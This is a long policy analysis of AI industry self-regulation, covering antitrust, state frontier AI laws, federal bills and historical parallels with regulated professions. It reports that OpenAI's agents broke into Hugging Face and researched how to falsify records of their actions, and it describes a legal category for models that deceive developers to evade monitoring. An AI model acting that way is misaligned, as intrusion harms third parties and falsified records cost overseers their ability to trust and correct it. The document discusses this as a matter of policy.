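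Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace ...*, allows self-regulators a narrow role within public oversight but warns against a system that favours a few established companies and their investors. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, was harsher, calling the technology industry's efforts to regulate itself "a proven failure" and urging Congress to act (ABC News: *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

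Meta's reported opposition, by contrast, came from doubt that new AI regulation was needed, which Zuckerberg and Huang had both expressed. Meta also had a commercial reason to object, since three of its competitors were designing a body that might later set conditions for its models. Its opposition may have made the result worse for Meta, because a federal agency would have had to hear its objections to a proposed rule, while a private body can adopt the rule without listening to a company that hasn't joined.

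### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually write technical standards together, because courts weigh the benefits of a standard against its harm to competition. An agreement to limit output is much riskier. A coordinated slowdown could look like one, because the companies would be agreeing to release better models later than they would if they were competing.

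Good intentions may not be a legal defence for an agreement between competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a private group could not overrule it. If AI companies agreed to slow down for safety, opponents would probably cite this precedent against them.

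On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because the leaders could have reached the same opinion independently. A standards body with the power to coordinate a slowdown would make an agreement much easier to prove, because its rules would be the agreement.

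Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right about different kinds of cooperation. Without a waiver, companies can probably agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, but they would be taking a serious legal risk if they agreed to stop training larger models. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

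Setting a standard that shuts out a competitor can also break the law. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that the steel company being sued could be liable, even though many states adopted the association's code as law. Developers of open models might bring a similar case if their competitors wrote a safety standard that only closed models could meet.

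FINRA has more antitrust protection because Congress told the SEC to supervise it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commission rates were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to review them and had used it. This immunity does not cover everything brokers do, and Nasdaq dealers had to settle the odd-eighths claims.

### North Carolina Dental Board v. FTC

The Supreme Court's best-known recent decision on professionals who regulate their competitors concerned North Carolina's dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists. When shops and salons began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them or their suppliers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an attempt to suppress competition.

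The board replied that it was a state agency, and states are generally immune from federal antitrust law. In 2015 the Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. It held that when active members of an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not compete in the same market, must examine the board's decision as well as the procedure it followed, and must be able to veto or change the decision.

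The ruling limits the states' immunity from antitrust law. It does not apply directly to the Standards Authority, a private body with no state powers and therefore no such immunity. The Authority would be subject to ordinary antitrust law, under which many of its planned activities are probably legal. The ruling would matter more if a state such as California gave the Authority official powers. The companies could then claim the state's immunity only if the state had clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervised the result.

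Federal backing would work differently, because protection from one federal law generally has to come from another federal law. A president cannot waive antitrust law by executive order unless Congress has given him that power. The draft order might have reassured the companies about how the Justice Department would treat them, but it could not have stopped private customers from suing.

The Court reasoned that people who compete in a market may confuse their own interests with the public's, even when they act in good faith, and so need an independent supervisor. The SEC supervises FINRA, but the plan reported in September gives the Standards Authority no such supervisor.

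The companies can reduce the antitrust risk without a new law by asking the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge the plan. A favourable letter would not stop chatbot subscribers from suing for three times their losses, however. A 2004 law also limits the damages that a standards body can owe if it notifies the authorities and follows open, balanced procedures, but it does not protect the body's members.

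## State laws and federal bills on frontier AI

No law would back the Standards Authority, but the companies planning it already have some legal duties. California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws before OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most of the activity in Congress came after that admission, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law.

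### Three states

California enacted a frontier AI law on its second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill to prevent catastrophes involving the largest models, and then asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, follows the group's report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

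New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which legislators later amended to bring it closer to SB 53. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, the bill's sponsor said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

The laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, a smaller company that trained such a model would still have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

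| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration and incident reports, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can sue for penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
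| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law differs in two further ways, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). It covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, and it defines a catastrophe as 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the other states set the threshold at more than 50. The New York figures may predate the law's amendments, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the Illinois definitions closely track New York's amended Act.

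### What California requires

AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and say how far outsiders took part. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it explains the removal and keeps the original for five years.

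SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and tell the attorney general about a serious danger.

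The Act's duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or alters model weights, injury or death after a company loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

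The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so probably only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify records of their actions, but the company could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer could therefore lose control of a model that breaks into another company and still have an arguable case for not telling the state. An early federal draft did not require actual harm, but it also left out deception by models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

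### Frameworks with legal force

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the largest developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but objected that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The Act therefore makes publication compulsory and lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

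In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and then doubled the interval between tests. Under SB 53, the late tests would have exposed it to a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. The longer interval would still have been legal if Anthropic had published the change and a justification within 30 days. The law lets no official reject the justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 was already in force but did not require the company to keep the promise.

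The Act also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises "regular" testing has much less to fear from the attorney general than one that commits to a precise test every three months, because the precise commitment is easier to break. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, since journalists and rival companies can see when one becomes vaguer.

The penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and a far smaller share for a company like Google, though fines for repeated violations could add up.

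On the five-step scale from pledge to state agency, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are just above the first step. Each company still writes its own rules, but the state can fine it for breaking them, as if each doctor wrote a personal code of conduct and the government enforced it. The RAISE Act goes slightly further by creating an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who do not need its approval for their frameworks.

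### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety requirements. A company that qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets conditions for the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read those documents on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's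 report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as under the White House accord. And the audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, not whether its model is safe. Since the law lets each company set its own thresholds, a company could pass by following a weak framework.

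Registration begins a year before the audits. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the state's costs. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed. The list resembles the GMC's register of doctors, which doctors also pay for, but the bill gives Illinois no power to refuse to register a developer as unfit. SB 315 is therefore a little further along the scale than the other two laws, but well short of the third step, where a government agency would have to approve the rules.

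California and Illinois may change these arrangements as they learn more. California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions that decide which companies SB 53 covers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The European code of practice

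The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

These duties are broad, so the details come from a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the large model providers had separate meetings with the drafters. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The same duties apply to companies that don't sign, but they must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,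 and Meta refused.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the discretion this leaves to companies and the industry's role in setting standards could weaken the Act's limits on AI agents. They also credit the code with requiring extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little.

The code seems to fit the third step of the scale, because industry helps write the rules and a public authority approves them. Enforcement is closer to the fifth step, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies directly and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

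### Three proposals in Congress

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, House members responded to the Hugging Face incident with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. It was only partly a response to the break-in, since Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

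That draft would have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought this provision made it harmful overall. The July bill kept a narrower version, which would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

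In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's incidents. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and states to stay free to go further. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

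*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy |
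| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | No general requirement | Every advanced model needs it | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| New liability for developers | None that Hashim and colleagues mention | None that Hashim and colleagues mention | For unintended actions by their models against third parties |
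| Place on the five-step scale | Part of the fifth step, since the state could stop a release but would set no binding safety standards | Fifth step, with private evaluators | Fifth step |

Independent verification organisations, an idea also found in California's SB 813, are private bodies that check developers. They can probably hire experts more easily than a government can. Gardhouse and her co-authors warn that governments already struggle to provide the expertise needed to supervise AI agents. But government evaluators would depend less on the companies' goodwill. The SAFE AI Act would have them test models before internal use as well as before release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps its own inspectors at power stations.

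The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. The same limit could bind all American developers, which would address Anthropic's argument that one company cannot safely pause alone, at least with respect to its American competitors.

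They see the SAFE AI Act's timetable as its main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If AI continued to improve at twice its earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, developers would make as much progress in those 18 months as they would have made in about three years at the earlier rate.

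None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. They may have a better chance with the Democrats in control, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

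### What the companies want

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws gradually become a national standard. The state laws it has endorsed let companies decide most of what the frameworks contain, so this support is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept rules written by others.

The companies disagree about what the federal government should do. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the public positions of five of them:

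- **Anthropic** wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It also suggests assigning auditors at random, which would stop companies from choosing lenient ones.
- **OpenAI** wants the Commerce Department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation to become the main testing body, but does not say whether it should be able to halt a release.
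- **Google** wants an industry-funded body under government supervision. Developers would certify their own models to it before a major release, and established audit firms would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own process.
- **Microsoft** proposed licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them, though its main statement dates from 2023.
- **Meta** rejects review before release, saying that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead. It would give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training is still under way.

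Google proposes a supervised self-regulator, the third step on the scale. But the Standards Authority it is planning with OpenAI and Anthropic would lack the government supervision that Google recommends.

Anthropic's public position is the strictest of the four recent ones, but its private lobbying may be softer. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim favours strong regulation, and a company may propose a modest bill because it thinks a stronger one would fail. Even so, the draft is better evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to ask Congress for than an essay is.

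### The administration's opposition

The Trump administration has consistently opposed state regulation of AI developers. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 despite the administration's opposition.

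Officials became more worried about frontier AI after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, the White House had dismissed the risks for months and then changed course. It still did not support strict laws. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

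The administration's practice may be stricter than its language. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But the practice depends on the president, who could change his mind or veto a bill that would make it permanent. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and only one Republican is sponsoring any of the three current proposals.

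## Does the sequence of scandal, inquiry and imposed oversight predict what will happen to AI?

The history of British doctors suggests a sequence in which a scandal shows that a group has failed to police itself, an official inquiry explains how, and the legislature gives the job to outsiders. If AI companies follow the same path, the break-ins of July 2026 were the scandal, and an inquiry and a law would come next.

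The prediction could be wrong, because some groups have kept control after a scandal and an inquiry, and others have lost it without any scandal.

### Seven groups compared

The table adds American brokers to the six groups from earlier sections. The brokers' scandal was the stock market crash of October 1929, after which the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora questioned leading bankers in Senate hearings. Division means that a substantial part of the group publicly wanted something different from the rest.

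| Group | Identifiable victims | Inquiry able to compel evidence | Government willing to legislate | Division within the group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctors | Yes, dead children and murdered patients | Yes | Yes | Yes, over how far to reform the GMC | Independent regulator |
| Lawyers in England and Wales | Thousands of unhappy clients, none of them famous | No | Yes | Yes, between solicitors and barristers and among solicitors | Separate regulators under an overseer |
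| US auditors | Yes, Enron's staff and investors | Yes | Yes | Little | Independent regulator |
| UK auditors | Yes, workers and pensioners | Partly, since MPs could summon witnesses but the Kingman review could not | Ministers promised a law and then dropped it | Little | No new regulator |
| British newspapers | Yes, including a murdered girl's family | Yes | At first, but later ministers would not bring the law into force | Some, though most large publishers stayed together | Self-regulation under a stronger industry body |
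| US nuclear operators | No proven injuries | Yes | Yes, but a government regulator already existed | None | Self-regulation alongside that regulator |
| US brokers | Yes, small investors who lost their savings | Yes | Yes | Yes, between firms serving the public and the stock exchange's leaders | Supervised self-regulator |

Six of the seven groups had a scandal. Of those six, doctors and American auditors lost control of their own regulation, brokers kept part of it under a government agency, and the other three kept what they had or built something stronger themselves. Lawyers lost control without a scandal. So a scandal is neither necessary nor sufficient to end self-regulation.

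Victims and a powerful inquiry do not explain why governments imposed oversight in some cases and not others, because newspapers had both and escaped it. The government's willingness to legislate fits the outcomes best, but this explanation is nearly circular, since any government that passed a law was willing to pass one. Willingness would be a more useful predictor if outsiders could recognise it in advance. Ministers' promises would have misled them on auditing, where the British government said for years that it would legislate and did not.

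Division within a profession is more informative. Doctors, lawyers and brokers were all divided, and a legislature can overrule a divided group while claiming the support of some of its members. But American auditors lost control of their own regulation without much division, so division can't be essential.

### How long it took

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act became law 240 days later, on 30 July 2002. Only 35 of those days came after WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts.

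Reform took far longer for doctors. The GMC finished its hearings on the Bristol surgeons in June 1998, and the council without an elected majority took over in January 2009, ten and a half years later. The lag is seven and a half years measured from the Bristol inquiry's report, and about four measured from the fifth Shipman report. Any claim about how quickly scandal leads to reform therefore depends heavily on the event it is measured from.

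For lawyers, six years and seven months passed between the competition authority's report of March 2001 and the Act of October 2007. For brokers, four years and eight months passed between the crash and the Securities Exchange Act of June 1934, and another four years passed before the law on brokers' associations. Much of the delay before the 1934 Act was a wait for a different president. Roosevelt took office in March 1933 and signed the Act 15 months later.

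OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. A federal law would arrive in mid-March 2027 if it took as long as Sarbanes–Oxley, or in early 2037 if it took as long as the GMC's reform. A ten-year range is of little use as a forecast, but it means that the lack of a federal law after less than five months doesn't show whether AI will follow the same sequence.

Promises made to avoid regulation can also last a long time. The American accountants' peer review system lasted from 1977 to 2002, and the Press Complaints Commission from 1991 to 2014.

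### Famous cases

These seven cases are well known partly because of what followed the scandals, which makes the sequence look more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 professions have a scandal and ten of them lose control of their own rules. If historians write about nine of those ten, because a new law gives the story an ending, but only five of the other 90, a reader of all their books will find 14 scandals, nine of which ended self-regulation. That reader will conclude that scandals usually end self-regulation, when only one in ten did.

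The sample has other faults. All seven groups are British or American, and the cases are not independent. The same British government reformed doctors and lawyers, and may have learned from one while dealing with the other. With seven cases and four variables, several explanations will fit the outcomes equally well.

A few cases aren't enough to estimate how likely AI companies are to lose control of their own rules, but the newspaper case alone refutes the claim that scandal and inquiry always lead to imposed oversight. The cases can also show how a change came about, as when the Senate passed the stronger audit bill soon after WorldCom's confession.

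A much larger study, *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, avoids some of these problems. It compares the timing of accounting scandals and accounting rules in 26 countries over more than 200 years, and identifies more than 2,000 episodes of scandal, according to ECGI's *Corporate scandals and regulation*. Between 1970 and 2015, an average year had 33.1 scandals and 14.7 episodes of regulation, or more than two scandals for each episode of regulation. Even if every episode of regulation had been a response to a scandal, many scandals would have had no separate regulatory response.

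*Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, by Hail, Tahoun and Wang, reports that scandals also tend to follow earlier attempts at reform, and concludes that this casts doubt on how well regulation protects the public. One possible reason is that new rules create new offences and put more people to work looking for them. The study is only indirect evidence about AI, because it covers accounting rules in general and most of those do not take power away from a profession. But it fits what happened to English solicitors, whose new regulator failed to stop Axiom Ince.

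### A second shock and a waiting bill

In several cases the decisive event was a second shock that came when a bill was already waiting. The WorldCom scandal was that shock for the audit bill. *Billionaire Backlash*, a book by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, finds the same pattern in other cases (reviewed in Prospect, *A right good scandal*, 2026).

One of their examples is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. By June 2013 the draft had been in the European Parliament for almost 18 months and had attracted more than 3,000 amendments, most of them from outside the EU. Then Edward Snowden's leaks showed that American spies had been collecting ordinary people's data from technology companies. The Parliament passed the law the following March with only ten votes against.

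Another example is the Dodd–Frank Act, the main American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Republicans were blocking it in the Senate in April 2010 when Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about embarrassing internal emails. Republicans gave up blocking the bill almost at once, and it became law within three months. Culpepper and Lee argue that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, but opposing it had become politically riskier.

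British auditors also had two shocks, BHS and Carillion, but ministers had no bill ready when people were angriest.

Culpepper and Lee add that a scandal changes public opinion on what they call a hard issue, where most voters know that they don't understand the details, but does little once people have made up their minds. In 2015 journalists revealed that Exxon's own scientists had understood global warming since the late 1970s, but most Americans had firm views on the climate by then, and the news had no visible effect on policy. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation.

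The reviewer doubts that the theory still works, because its best examples are at least ten years old and partisan media have since made it harder for the public to agree on what a scandal means. The worry is reasonable, and all the successful reforms in the table are even older.

Finally, politicians need to lack a respectable reason to say no, such as press freedom or the cost to business.

### Whether scandal only affects the timing

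Deeper changes may make reform likely, with a scandal deciding only when it happens. Dixon-Woods and colleagues warn against treating scandals as "simple determinants of change", and the dates of reform for doctors and lawyers support them. The Legal Services Board took up its full powers over lawyers in January 2010, a year after doctors lost their majority on the GMC's council, although lawyers had had no comparable scandal.

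This argument explains Britain in the 2000s well but is weaker elsewhere. Congress had been considering regulation of accountants since the 1970s but passed the law only after Enron, so any deeper causes had been present for a quarter of a century without being enough. In Britain, the case for a stronger audit regulator remained eight years after Carillion, but none had been created. If a reform can wait that long for a trigger, or never happen because the opportunity passes, then the outcome depends heavily on timing.

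If deeper causes matter most, a change of government could be enough to bring in an AI regulator, but if triggers matter most, even a government more sympathetic to regulation might do nothing until there is a worse incident.

### Frontier AI in December 2026

**There are few identifiable victims.** The main victim of the July attack was a company. Families have sued over suicides they blame on chatbots, but those cases mainly concern how companies treat vulnerable users and do not show that a company cannot control its most capable models. There may also be victims nobody has heard of. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, raised the concern that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public.

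**AI has partly faced an inquiry able to compel evidence.** Alabama and California have served subpoenas on OpenAI, but a state prosecutor's investigation is narrower than a public inquiry. Before the Senate hearing, its chairman, Josh Hawley, sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to keep testing after the company had detected the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Hawley invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify, but Altman declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators heard from outside experts and a former OpenAI researcher, whereas Levin had been able to read Goldman's emails aloud to the executives responsible.

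Congress can be tougher when it wants to. In early December, members of both parties questioned the head of Nvidia about whether its chips had reached China through a customer, and Hashim and colleagues thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely.

**Some states are willing to legislate, but Washington is not yet.** For about two weeks in September, the Senate looked as if it might act. On 15 September Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold 2026) reported that by 29 September talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November election. At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked a safety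 bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass.

The AI industry is considerably divided over regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June (Thomas, 2026), while the heads of Meta and Nvidia doubted that new rules were needed. Even the three that want regulation disagree about how much power Washington should have, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Elon Musk praised the idea of a body like FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), so the division doesn't follow the usual commercial rivalries.

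AI companies can also argue that American restraint would help China, and many politicians agree. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, thought policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China would let AI agents operate unchecked when it restricts the internet so severely. His point weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because China could control AI strictly at home and still develop it quickly. The argument may protect AI companies the way press freedom protected newspapers.

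Public opinion is less of an obstacle. Eighty per cent of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows, according to Lawfare. AI still seems to be a hard issue in Culpepper and Lee's sense, one on which a scandal could change minds. That may change, because nearly all the sponsors of the current federal proposals are Democrats. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, they may interpret the next incident as they did FTX.

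### Whether law will wait for a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws before the July break-in, and lawyers in England lost self-regulation without a disaster. Legislators can evidently act on a risk before it has killed anyone, and some British MPs want to do the same. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or stop a dangerous system.

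But the laws that came early are mild. They let each company write its own framework, and none requires approval before release. The stronger bills in Congress came after the break-ins and have not passed. In Britain, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the government's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards.

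The opposite view is that politicians will impose real limits only after people have died. The history of financial regulation and the Senate's loss of interest in September give this view some support. At the hearing Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said people may not be so lucky next time. The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that they could not wait years for a complete system of AI governance. Both were asking Congress not to wait, rather than predicting that it would. Waiting is risky because some harms from AI might be impossible to reverse.

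The two views are mostly about different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. Duties to publish and report have been imposed before a catastrophe and will probably spread. A power to stop a model would burden companies much more, so they have more reason to resist it. The GDPR is probably the example most favourable to early action, because it is a demanding law that followed a scandal in which nobody died. If AI law follows the same pattern, a strong law might need a shocking revelation rather than a catastrophe. One of the lawsuits over the break-in could produce such a revelation if it brings OpenAI's internal emails into open court.

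### Three possible endings

| Ending | Events that would point to it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed pledges | Companies sign further promises, and one of them misses a deadline without any penalty | The signatories of the White House accord have agreed dates, and several companies have signed the Dumfries House Principles |
| Supervised self-regulator | A government agency gains the power to approve the Standards Authority's rules, and developers have to join | The Authority has not opened, and the plan reported in September included no government supervisor |
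| Independent regulator | A bill with several Republican sponsors passes a committee, Congress provides money for the regulator, and public officials appoint its head | Congress has three main proposals, with one Republican sponsor between them |

The six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but this would reveal very little, because they would probably do so whichever ending was coming. It would reveal more if the government chose the auditors or approved the standards they use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American audit board, with standards that need final government approval. If Washington gave the Standards Authority that job, AI would be moving towards a supervised self-regulator.

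Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give its accord legal force. Legal force could lead to either of the stronger endings, depending on who wrote the detailed rules and who could punish a company for breaking them.

Renewed pledges look like the most likely outcome while Trump is president, because the administration prefers them and the companies can agree to them quickly. A supervised self-regulator is the next most plausible in that period, since three leading developers have already supported something like it and part of the administration helped design one. An independent regulator would probably require either a second shock while Congress was considering a serious bill or a different president in January 2029. These outcomes could also follow one another, as they did for American accountants, whose 1977 promises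 delayed an independent regulator for 25 years.

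## Features of the reforms that could be used for AI

The British reforms suggest five safeguards that could keep a new AI regulator from repeating the failures of the old professional bodies: separating regulation from lobbying, having different people investigate and judge cases, appointing outsiders to the board, requiring employers to report problems, and setting up a meta-regulator to oversee the regulator. A voluntary body could adopt some of these immediately, but most would need legislation.

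### Keeping lobbying out of the regulator

Clementi did not believe that one council could consistently both regulate lawyers and lobby for them. An AI industry body could avoid this conflict by leaving lobbying to other organisations and adopting the lawyers' rule that nobody may hold a decision-making role in both regulation and lobbying. Thomas's plan for an AI version of FINRA would not follow this rule, because every large developer would have a board seat and those developers also lobby for themselves.

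The body would also need an income that its members couldn't cut when they disliked a decision. The Law Society restricted the money for handling complaints in the 1990s, and a body with a few very large members would be more exposed to this kind of pressure.

Solicitors lobby largely through the Law Society, which can campaign against a proposal from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), but the SRA can still adopt it. Separating regulation from lobbying at an AI industry body would likewise leave decisions to people who do not represent the companies. It would not reduce the lobbying, because Google and OpenAI can lobby for themselves.

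### A separate judge

Dame Janet Smith wanted the General Medical Council to stop judging cases that it had investigated and brought itself. AI companies combine even more roles. Anthropic's staff, for example, write its safety policy, test its models and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

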